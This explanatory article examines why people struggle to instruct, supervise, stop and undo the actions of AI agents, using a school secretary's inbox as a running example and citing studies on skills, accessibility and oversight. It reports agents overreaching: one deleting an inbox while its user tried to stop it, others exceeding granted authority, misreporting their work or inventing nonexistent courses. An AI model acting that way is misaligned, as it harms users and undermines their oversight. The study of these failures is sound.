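# Usability and Accessibility Barriers to Controlling Autonomous Software

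## What it takes to control software that acts on its own

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps by acting in other programs or services. If someone asks about a refund, a chatbot writes back with advice, whereas an agent can open the shop's website, fill in the return form and send it. Some agents reach other services through connections meant for programs. A computer-use agent works through the screen, roughly as a person would. It takes in a picture or description of the screen, chooses something to click or type, does so, and then checks the screen again.

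Sellers use the word "agent" more loosely. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed 102 products marketed as agents, some of which may not strictly be agents. Under their stricter definition, an agent has at least some of four properties: the person and the software divide up who decides what and when; the software acts in an environment instead of only producing text; it works through many steps, alternating reasoning with action; and the person has to supervise it, step in and recover from its mistakes. The fourth is more a job for the customer than a property of the product.

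It is hard to say how many people have taken on that job. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agents and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task, most often booking a restaurant. The figures come from a public relations firm that helps brands show up in AI answers. Its documents give current use as 7% in one place and 8% in another, and its press release does not include the survey's definition of an agent, so the figures support only a rough estimate of under a tenth. Chatbots are far more common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put their users at 49% of US adults in February. Many people therefore know how to ask an AI model for something but have never had to watch one act.

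### Clearing an inbox

Suppose a school secretary has 3,000 unread messages and wants an agent to deal with them. First she has to *instruct* it. She types "clear out my inbox but keep anything important". Any colleague would understand this, but it specifies very little. "Clear out" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe, and important messages can be hard to identify. For example, the receipt for a laptop still under warranty looks like every other message from that shop.

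She also has to *permit* the agent's actions. The agent needs access to her mail account, and she must choose whether it may only read and archive or also delete and send. She can decide case by case through approval prompts (requests to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it). She can also decide in advance by setting standing rules for each kind of action, such as "always allow archiving," "ask before deleting" and "never send."

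Once the agent is running, the user can *follow* it. Most agents show a trace, which is a record of their steps, reasons and perhaps screenshots. The trace may grow by several lines a second while the user has other work to do.

Then she has to *check* the result. The agent reports that it archived 2,870 messages and kept 130. Reviewing the 130 will not help much, because a mistake that matters is probably among the archived messages. It also will not reveal overreach, meaning action beyond the task. For example, the agent may also have unsubscribed her from the district's safety bulletins.

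If she notices something wrong halfway through, she has to *stop* the agent, which means finding the right control and having it take effect before the next batch of messages goes out. This can fail badly, as it did in February 2026, when an agent deleted a user's inbox while the user was trying to stop it. Finally, she may want to *undo* what the agent did. She can easily restore archived messages, and she can recover deleted ones if the mail service still holds them, but she can't take back a reply that has reached a parent's phone.

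*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes delegation more briefly, as a user handing over a task, deciding how much autonomy to grant, and rejoining the work where they kept a say. The longer list is useful because it shows how problems at one step affect later ones. Users have more to check after giving a vague instruction and more to undo after granting broad permissions. Oversight, which means noticing and correcting unwanted behaviour, mostly happens late in the job, but the secretary's choices in the first minute determine much of its difficulty.

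### The two gulfs

In *Cognitive Engineering*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1986) began with a mismatch between people's goals, which they express in their own terms ("keep the milk cold"), and a machine's controls and states, which are defined in the machine's terms. The *gulf of execution* is the distance from a person's goal to an action the machine accepts. To cross it, the person forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and performs it. The *gulf of evaluation* is the distance from the machine's state to a judgement about whether the goal has been met. To cross it, the person perceives the state, interprets it and compares it with what they wanted. These six steps, together with setting the goal, make up Norman's seven stages of action, though he warned that real activity skips and repeats stages.

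His own refrigerator showed how wide the gulfs can be even for a simple device. It had a labelled dial for each of its two compartments, but turning the freezer dial also changed the temperature of the milk. He suspected that a single thermostat served both compartments. The temperature took 24 hours to settle, and by then he had forgotten what he had adjusted. He lacked a good mental model, a picture in his head of what the system does and how it will respond. Unless a designer narrows a gulf by changing the machine, the user has to narrow it by learning how the machine works.

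Delegation widens the gulf of evaluation. When the secretary deletes a message by hand, she sees the message and then sees it vanish, but when an agent deletes it, she gets a sentence about it later. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes this drawback of working through language. The interface becomes an intermediary to a hidden world, and the user handles descriptions instead of things. The paper also shows that having the information on the screen may not be enough. Someone who wants to know how fast a tank is filling can work it out from a gauge that shows only the water level, but has to watch the gauge and do the arithmetic. An agent's trace often leaves the user with similar work, because the answer to "did I lose anything I need?" is somewhere in its 3,000 lines.

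The claim needs more care for the gulf of execution, because agents narrow it in one respect. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that users of language models no longer have to translate an intention into menus and clicks, which is true and is why people want agents. The paper argues that a new difficulty replaces this work, the "gulf of envisioning", in which users may not know what the model can do, how to phrase the request, or what to expect back. Norman already counts forming the intention as part of crossing the gulf of execution, so the disagreement is partly about where that gulf begins. Issuing a command is now very easy, but issuing one that rules out the wrong results is harder than before, because the old "delete" button did one thing and "clear out my inbox" could permit thousands of different actions.

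A chatbot given a badly specified request writes a bad paragraph, but an agent given the same request takes actions the user may not have wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from the way its user expected the work to be done. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories, including exceeding the authority the user had granted, misreporting what the agent had done, and spending time without making progress. They then presented scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice.

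That pairing is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch mistakes, though the study collected opinions about noticeability and did not test whether people spot the failures. It also found that people who had experienced a given failure rated it easier to notice than others did. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can only report failures they noticed, so the group who reported experiencing a failure excludes anyone who missed it.

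### Old arguments about handing over control

Norman worried in 1986 about "overautomation", in which a powerful system turns its user into a passive observer. He also thought that systems with too little power leave users feeling just as far from control, because every step is laborious. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a public debate over the same trade-off, is still the usual starting point for asking whether people should delegate to software at all.

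Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the effect within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, with sliders to filter them. He argued that people who can see what they are doing can take responsibility for it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that files on a computer no longer stayed where their owners had put them, and that users had less training and more to keep track of. She said that overloaded people delegate, and that she would not fix her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface.

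Maes and Shneiderman ended their debate closer together than its billing suggested. Maes held that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand an agent and take control back from it. Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself. But Maes had also limited her case to problems where errors did little harm, such as a poor suggestion of a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her most adventurous example, an agent that sold second-hand goods, had numerical limits, such as asking $12 for a CD, going no lower than $9 and taking up to two months. An instruction like "Keep anything important" sets no such precise limit. Agents that delete mail and spend money no longer meet the conditions under which the two nearly agreed. Some of Shneiderman's ideas have since returned in AI products, and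 *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists visual, direct-manipulation tools among the alternatives to writing prompts.

A harder objection to delegation comes from earlier experience with chemical plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to remove unreliable human operators still leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. In practice, they must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but skill fades without use. It also requires an understanding of the current situation, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even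 highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The most reliable systems, which almost never need human intervention, may therefore require the most operator training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading the prompts they approve, and intermediate steps that pile up faster than anyone can review them. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers. The argument fits home and office use imperfectly, because the problem is milder there in some ways and worse in others. Sorting email is not a delicate skill like steadying a chemical process, and the secretary will not forget how to do it. But she will lose her sense of the situation.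 After a month of agent-sorted mail, she no longer knows what was in it, so she has little to check the agent's summary against. Unlike her, Bainbridge's operators had training and a shift in which watching was their job.

Close checking can also cancel out the benefit of the software. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with computer help because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who similarly complained that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the work.

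### Three ways to fail at one stop button

A lack of technical skill is only one of three possible reasons someone cannot control an agent, and each needs a different fix. The button that is supposed to stop the agent in the secretary's inbox illustrates all three.

A user may lack the technical skill to stop everything an agent has started. If she presses a large, red, clearly labelled stop button, the agent stops, but a separate script it started earlier can keep deleting messages. To end the script, she would have to open a list of running processes and recognise the right one, which a clearer button would not help her do.

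The button's usability, or how easily and accurately the intended users can do the task, may be poor. For example, it might be a small grey square that appears only when the pointer passes over it, right beside an identical square that closes the window and leaves the agent running. A software engineer in a hurry could also miss it or click the wrong square.

Or the button may have poor accessibility, meaning that people with certain disabilities cannot perceive, understand or operate it. It could be big, obvious and effective for everyone who uses a mouse, but impossible to reach with a keyboard and unlabeled in the code. A blind secretary then cannot use it to stop the software, however much she knows about processes and scripts.

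The 1997 debate touched on this barrier only briefly. An audience member asked how Shneiderman would turn his diagrams into speech for a blind person. Shneiderman didn't explain how, but he called the concern legitimate, said that alternatives to visual displays were important, and added that blind users are often good at spatial navigation.

People who cannot see the screen operate most software with a screen reader, a program that turns the screen's contents into speech or braille. Screen readers are one kind of assistive technology. Others include magnifiers and the switches that some people with limited movement use instead of a keyboard. On a web page, a screen reader generally works from the accessibility tree rather than the image on the display. The browser builds this tree, a structured description of the page's contents and controls, when it loads the page. Each control in the tree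 should have a name ("Stop"), a role (button) and, where it matters, a state (such as unavailable). The screen reader speaks these entries, for example as "Stop, button." The user moves through the page with keystrokes or gestures, either item by item or by jumping to the next heading, link or button.

What a screen reader can report therefore depends on what the developer put into the code. If the stop button is an icon with no text behind it, the user may hear only "button". If the developer made it from a plain box that responds to clicks, the accessibility tree may contain no button at all. Changes on the screen are also easier to miss. A sighted person can notice a warning at the edge of the screen while reading something else, but a screen reader user hears the item they are on and learns of a change elsewhere only if the developer marked that part of the page for announcement. An agent's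 window changes constantly, so marking all of it would produce more speech than the user could follow, and the developer has to choose which changes to announce.

Many agents read the accessibility tree too, since it is compact and already names the controls. A missing label can then cause trouble for both the agent and its blind user at the same control. Agents that work from screenshots do not depend on the label, so they may well be able to press a "Delete all" button that their blind users cannot find.

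## The technical skills that control requires, and who has them

Stopping the leftover script in the secretary's inbox takes technical knowledge, as does using many other agent controls. A user without that knowledge can press the right button and still not get the result she expects.

### What the controls take for granted

Some agents let the user choose a folder for them to work in. This protects everything outside the folder, provided she knows where her files are and which copies are synchronised. If the folder synchronises with a shared drive, files the agent deletes will also disappear from her colleagues' computers. Accounts cause a similar problem. If she has signed in to both her work and personal mail in one browser, a computer-use agent working in that browser may be able to open either, even if she meant it to use only one.

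When a user connects an agent to a mail service, a consent screen usually lists the *access scopes* the agent requests, such as reading or sending messages. A scope often covers the whole mailbox and can last until the user revokes it in the mail service's own settings. A user who doesn't know this may delete the agent's app and believe she has ended its access.

Using a stop button requires some idea of which programs, or *processes*, are running and on which computer. Putting a laptop to sleep halts an agent that runs on the laptop, but it doesn't stop an agent on the vendor's servers or a job that the agent has scheduled there for midnight.

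An activity history is a kind of *log*, a list of events with their times. To use one, the secretary has to find the deletions among thousands of other entries and tell which succeeded and which failed. She has no reason to know that in a technical log, 204 beside a deletion typically means that it succeeded and 403 means that the server refused it.

Restore buttons depend on *backups*, which are earlier copies kept where the agent could not alter them. Users may mistake a synchronised folder for a backup, but synchronisation also copies deletions, and the service may keep deleted files for only a few weeks.

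### What the population surveys show

The large skills surveys do not directly test the skills on this list, but they measure related abilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested how well adults aged 16 to 65 solve problems, including some whose circumstances change along the way, a skill it calls adaptive problem solving. The shares below are averages across participating OECD countries, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

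| Level | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 7.7% | Solve very simple problems, typically with one step, when they get explicit support |
| 1 | 21.5% | Reach a single stated goal in a few steps, with little irrelevant information around |
| 2 | 38.5% | Work through several steps towards one target, and cope with changes that are obvious and come one at a time |
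| 3 | 27.3% | Juggle several goals or constraints, and tell which of many changes matter |
| 4 | 5.0% | Define a badly specified problem themselves, and adapt when changes are unexpected or hard to see |

Supervising an agent in a full inbox looks most like Level 3, because the user has to keep several conditions in mind while the mailbox changes constantly, mostly in ways that don't matter. If that comparison is fair, about a third of adults test at the required level. The comparison is rough, since the OECD did not design its levels around agents, and people may do better with their own mail than with a test problem. Reading is also a constraint, because a long trace is much harder to read than the texts many adults can manage. In the same survey, 26% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, where people can manage a single page of up to a few hundred words with little to distract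 them.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, measures digital skills by asking people what they have done instead of testing them. Its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 40% of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills in 2025, although 93% went online at least once a week. Even in the Netherlands, the best-performing country, 16% lacked them.

The bar for "basic" digital skills is low. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, uses a similar measure, which it explains in *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025). A person has basic skills if they report at least one recent activity in each of five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. Reporting two or more in every area counts as above basic. Someone who looks up a product, sends email, types a letter, refuses to share her location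 and banks online would have basic skills even if she had never seen a log.

Worldwide data are much scarcer. Only eight countries had given the ITU data on overall skill levels, and the share of their internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%. Eight countries are too few to draw strong conclusions about the 6.3 billion people whom ITU (2026) estimates to be online. Where data exist, education is the strongest predictor of digital skills, according to ITU (2025), and the gaps in problem solving between the most and least educated users are large.

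Figures for single activities come closer to measuring the skills that controlling an agent requires. According to Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026), 79.2% of girls aged 16 to 19 who use the internet had copied or moved files in the previous three months. The share was lower in the general population, so more than a fifth of people aged 16 to 74 had not done so. About 24% had used advanced spreadsheet features, and fewer than 10% had written any code. On permissions, Euronews (2026), citing Eurostat, reports that 56.2% of EU internet users had restricted access to their location and 46% had limited access to their social media profiles or shared online storage.

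These numbers can understate or overstate people's ability to control autonomous software. A person who moved no files last spring may still know how. But a person who refused a location request only had to tap once on a prompt that appeared by itself, while revoking an agent's old access requires remembering that the access exists.

### Why "Johnny" can't

A list of someone's recent activities also doesn't show whether she could use an unfamiliar security tool. Alma Whitten of Carnegie Mellon University and J. D. Tygar of the University of California, Berkeley, tested that ability in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They chose PGP 5.0, an email encryption program, because its interface was good by the standards of consumer software.

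PGP gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, and only that user's private key can decrypt it. The private key also signs outgoing messages so that recipients can confirm who sent them. Whitten and Tygar gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes to play a political campaign volunteer who had to send a secret plan, signed and encrypted, to five teammates. Each participant had to create a pair of keys, share the public one, collect the teammates' public keys, and use the right key at each step.

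Four of the 12 succeeded. Three sent the secret without encrypting it. Seven at some point encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their teammates could not open it. One never worked out how to encrypt anything.

It was a small test of one program, and the participants had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew that security was the task. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that people normally sit down to send email, not to manage its security. They argued that security software needs a stricter standard of usability than other software. Under that standard, users must know which security tasks they have to do, be able to work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors and be comfortable enough to keep using the software. Avoiding dangerous errors matters because users cannot be sure of taking back a secret once it has gone out unprotected.

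The title played on Rudolf Flesch's *Why Johnny Can't Read* (1955), a bestseller that blamed poor reading on American schools' teaching methods rather than on the children. In computer security, "Johnny" is likewise a capable person who fails because the tool suits him poorly. Later researchers kept the name, for example in *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (2006), and Shome and colleagues used it for their study of agents.

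An agent could now do much of the 1999 task from one sentence, such as "send this to the five of them, encrypted". That might well have helped the seven people who picked the wrong key. It is less clear that it would have helped the three who exposed the secret, because if the agent had made the same mistake and reported success, they would have needed to understand encryption to catch it.

### How developers oversee agents

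Software developers have the knowledge that Johnny lacked, so their habits show what oversight involves for people with technical skill. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight work.

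*Control in advance* means configuring the agent before giving it a job. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent, and called it their most important asset. Developers have to foresee what might go wrong, which they mostly learned to do from earlier failures. One developer skipped this work and kept the default settings.

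In *joint planning*, the developer and the agent draft an approach together. The developers broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and some wrote the hardest part themselves to show the agent what they wanted. Planning this way requires knowing that a problem has several solutions and why one of them suits the project. Even these developers struggled to judge how much detail to give. One felt silly specifying the programming language when it seemed obvious.

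The developers did very little *live monitoring*, which means watching the agent's steps and intervening. Most never deliberately read its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job taking unusually long, which only helps someone who knows how long it should take. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and quick, so the finding may not apply to an agent that works for hours.

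*Later review* came up most in the interviews. Developers compared the old and new versions of each file, ran tests and, for serious work, read every line. They had to review the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. Reviewing code that someone else wrote is slow. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent quite a while working out the agent's code.

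Because all this takes so long, developers took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed a plan because the plan was good, or that the code was right because it passed the tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary. An office worker can skim a summary too, but she usually has no equivalent of the tests, such as an automatic check that her inbox still contains everything important.

### What changes with experience

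Anthropic can observe far more users of its coding agent, Claude Code, than an interviewer could. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by number of completed sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.

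Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this explanation. In another 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

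The figures don't establish that experienced users oversee agents better. Interruptions could have risen because tasks got harder, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the records don't show how many mistakes people missed. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have been slow to find the setting that turns this off. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest from the start.

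On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate AI check blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest. The February figures therefore describe how people behaved when manual approval was the default.

### How much of the problem is skill?

Experts also lose control of agents, which suggests that a lack of technical skill is not the main barrier. The user whose inbox an agent deleted in February 2026 was an AI safety researcher. In the tests that Anthropic ran before changing its default, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a clearly dangerous command appeared in an approval prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The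 testers' skills cannot have changed much in that time, so fatigue or habit is a better explanation for the decline.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also gives no breakdown by programming skill. But real users were permissive too. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed almost anything. Writing such a rule takes technical knowledge, so here skill let people remove a safeguard.

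Some evidence also suggests that people without technical training can direct an agent through technical work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to infer each user's occupation and judge how the session ended. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Verified success requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests. With partial successes included, the rates were 89% and 88%.

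Knowledge of the task itself mattered more. In Anthropic's study, for example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. After adjusting for the kind of work and similar factors, 15% of sessions by people the model rated as novices reached verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

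This is good evidence that plain-language instruction has lowered the skill needed to start technical work, but weaker evidence that people can tell whether the work is sound. Anthropic could not see what happened to the code afterwards, and it counted a user's explicit approval as evidence of success. A non-programmer who thanks the agent for a script with a hidden fault could therefore help that session count as a success. The expertise ratings have a related weakness, because the model based them partly on what users asked to verify and whether they corrected the agent. Those habits may improve a session's outcome, but they also leave more signs of success in the transcript.

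The difficulty is clearer among developers working outside their own field. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to trust the agent about a software library they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. This developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Both were experienced programmers who knew how to test software. The study did not include people who had never programmed, but the researchers expected them to have a harder time.

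How much a lack of technical skill matters therefore depends on what the agent leaves behind. The secretary knows best which messages her school needs, so she can recognise a mistake by checking the archive, without knowing any code. But if the agent also wrote a filter to sort future mail, it might handle every message correctly this week and delete next month's safety bulletins. To find that out beforehand, she would have to read the filter's rules or think of the right message to test it with.

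## Telling an agent what to do

The secretary asked for a clear inbox that still held anything important, not a filter that deletes safety bulletins. The agent had to turn her request into actions, but mail software has no command for "clear out". It can archive one message, or delete everything from one sender before a certain date, and each command needs a specific target and settings. The agent has to find elsewhere or guess whatever the secretary didn't supply.

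### From a request to a goal

An agent usually has context beyond the user's request, such as the vendor's standing instructions, notes saved from earlier conversations, and the messages it finds in the user's mailbox. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together don't settle which actions the user wants. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one setting but not in another. For example, "File this with the others" is clear enough if the others are all in one folder.

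Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sorted missing information into four kinds after looking at where agents failed on office tasks.

| What is missing | Example request | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | Who it is for and how long it should be |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight" | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where to find it |
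| Context | "Send the report to the team" | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

The secretary's "anything important" leaves out a constraint, and the vague wording makes the omission harder to notice, which may make things worse. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with vague wording such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail altogether sometimes left a gap that the agent could notice.

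When a user leaves details out of a request, an agent seems to fill in some of them from its model's training. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the web and write long reports. They gave the agents full questions and then versions with details removed. With the shorter versions, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more had no source in anything the agent had read during the task. The reports answered the original question less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a user who checked the citations would find little wrong with a report that answered a different question.

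Agents can also guess when making changes to a system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, all based on real incidents. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, and cues about how far the damage could spread affected their behavior only weakly. A careful human assistant would probably hesitate more over "delete the old database" than over "tidy the old notes".

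### What people don't know they left out

Some users could write better instructions, but people often discover what they left out only when they see the result. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which someone reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the new wording added information. The participants had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). Three people are a tiny sample, and omissions that nobody noticed don't appear in the logs. Still, the categories suggest why advice to "be specific" has limits. People can't supply a term they haven't learned, and they may not know they have a preference until an answer goes against it.

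Earlier work on home automation showed that exact rules don't remove the problem either. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let people connect a trigger to an action, for example "if it starts raining, send me an email". They need no AI model, and a program may fit on one line. But a trigger can be an *event*, which happens at a moment (the doorbell rings), or a *state*, which lasts (it is raining). Some actions finish by themselves, like brewing coffee, while others, like turning on a light, stay in effect until something reverses them.

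Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 60 people what trigger-action rules would do, such as "If it is between 3:00 - 4:00 pm, then turn the lights on". In IFTTT, turning the lights off again takes a separate rule, but when asked about this rule and a similar one about rain, participants expected the lights to stay on in only 33% of answers. They also disagreed about when a rule would start. For a rule that required both rain and a time between 3 and 4 pm, 38% thought the action could happen at any point while both were true, and 30% thought it would happen as soon as both became true.

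Huang and Cakmak then had 42 other people write rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off again. Another task was to send an email on days when the user got to work by 9:00. Half the participants combined "I arrive at work" with "it turns 9:00 am", so the rule would send the email only if they arrived at exactly 9:00.

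None of the 42 people had used IFTTT before, and practice would presumably help, but repairing faulty rules is also slow. In a study by Littman, Ur and Lu, 30 people spent a total of 84 hours, or nearly three hours each, debugging rules in a simulated smart home.

An agent can do some of this for people. It could work out that someone who wants the heating on in cold weather also wants it off afterwards. But when an agent writes a mail filter, the secretary ends up with the same kind of rule. She is worse off than Huang and Cakmak's participants because she didn't choose the rule's conditions and may not know it exists.

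### Thirty-one people and their first agent

Shome and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of newcomers instructing agents. They sorted the 102 products in their review by what the sellers promised. *Orchestration* products operate other software for the user, *creation* products make things such as slides and websites, and *insight* products do research and give advice. They then chose one task for each category: planning a three-day holiday with flights and a place to stay, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

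The 31 participants lived in the United States, and most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two tasks during an hour-long video call, thinking aloud for up to 20 minutes on each task. They used either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both of which could control a computer and let the user take over. These were 2025 products, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, so particular screens and faults that participants encountered may no longer exist.

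The researchers had picked tasks they knew were feasible, so it is less impressive that most participants completed them reasonably well. Participants then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each figure is the average score from 9 to 13 people. Operator's lead on holidays and Manus's lead on slides were statistically significant, though the researchers treat even these results as descriptive. The scores are high even though 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may have made people generous. The questionnaire also measures how usable a product feels, so people who didn't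 notice a failure had no reason to give a lower score.

The researchers grouped the difficulties into five barriers, beginning with *mismatched mental models*. Some participants typed only the first step of a task, expecting to give the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others misunderstood the agent's requests for them to take over. Operator had no slide-making tool, so it asked people to sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. One participant thought it was asking him to make the slides himself, and said "you're throwing the job back at me".

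Agents also *presumed trust* they hadn't earned. One participant didn't want to give the agent her Google account details. Another lost confidence because the agent looked for a hotel without asking whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza.

People wanted to work with the agents in different ways, but the agents mostly behaved as if everyone wanted to hand over the job and leave. One participant, who knew little about bats, asked for slides about them and got pictures with hardly any text. Those slides might have suited an expert who could talk over them.

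*Communication* took a lot of effort in both directions. Several people found the agents' logs hard to read, with the main steps buried among minor ones. Telling the agent what they wanted was hard too. Many preferred to choose their own flights because they couldn't easily write instructions for weighing air miles, stops and departure times together. One participant described how gaps arise between a person and an agent: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

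Finally, the agents judged their own progress and limits poorly. Operator kept circling around slide websites it couldn't control. Manus recommended nonexistent courses to a participant who would have preferred it to say it didn't know.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these difficulties are worse with agents than with chatbots or with doing the work by hand. Better models should get stuck less and invent fewer courses. But being better at operating websites wouldn't solve the hotel bed problem, because the agent still wouldn't know who is coming on the trip.

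### When a question is worth asking

An agent could have asked about the bed, but if it asked about everything, the user might as well book the room herself. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) gave a rule for deciding whether to ask. His program LookOut, built at Microsoft Research, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing, whichever had the highest *expected utility*. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

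Suppose the agent is considering whether to delete all the secretary's shop receipts, and let p be the probability that she wants this. The values here are illustrative, not measurements. Deleting the receipts is worth 1 if she wants it and −9 if she doesn't, since one of them is for the laptop under warranty. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 if she wants the receipts deleted, a little less than just doing it, because she has to stop and answer. If she doesn't want them deleted, asking is worth −0.2, because it interrupted her for nothing. The expected utilities are then:

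- Delete: 1 × p − 9 × (1 − p) = 10p − 9
- Ask: 0.8 × p − 0.2 × (1 − p) = p − 0.2
- Do nothing: 0

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.20. Deleting beats asking only when 10p − 9 > p − 0.2, that is, when p is above about 0.98. Even an agent that is 95% sure should ask, because a 5% chance of losing 9 is worse than the certain loss of 0.2 from asking.

A user may find questions more burdensome, perhaps because he types slowly or has to interrupt other work. If asking is worth 0.5 when he wants the action and −0.5 when he doesn't, its expected utility is p − 0.5.

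| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions cost little | p below 0.20 | p from 0.20 to about 0.98 | p above about 0.98 |
| Questions cost more | p below 0.50 | p from 0.50 to about 0.94 | p above about 0.94 |

The range in which the agent should ask shrinks at both ends. At p = 0.4 the agent now does nothing, although there is a 40% chance that the user wanted the job done. At p = 0.95 it deletes without asking and takes a 5% risk of a serious mistake. If the burden of answering a question were 0.9 or more, asking would never be the best choice. Making questions easier to answer therefore saves the user time and also makes it worthwhile for the agent to check with him before doing something risky.

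The rule works only if the agent can estimate p, the probability that the user has a given goal, accurately. LookOut had only one goal to estimate, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, some relevant to the calendar and some not. A general agent has no comparable examples for most requests. If it doesn't notice that a word in the request, such as "important", is vague, it will in effect set p close to 1 and go ahead.

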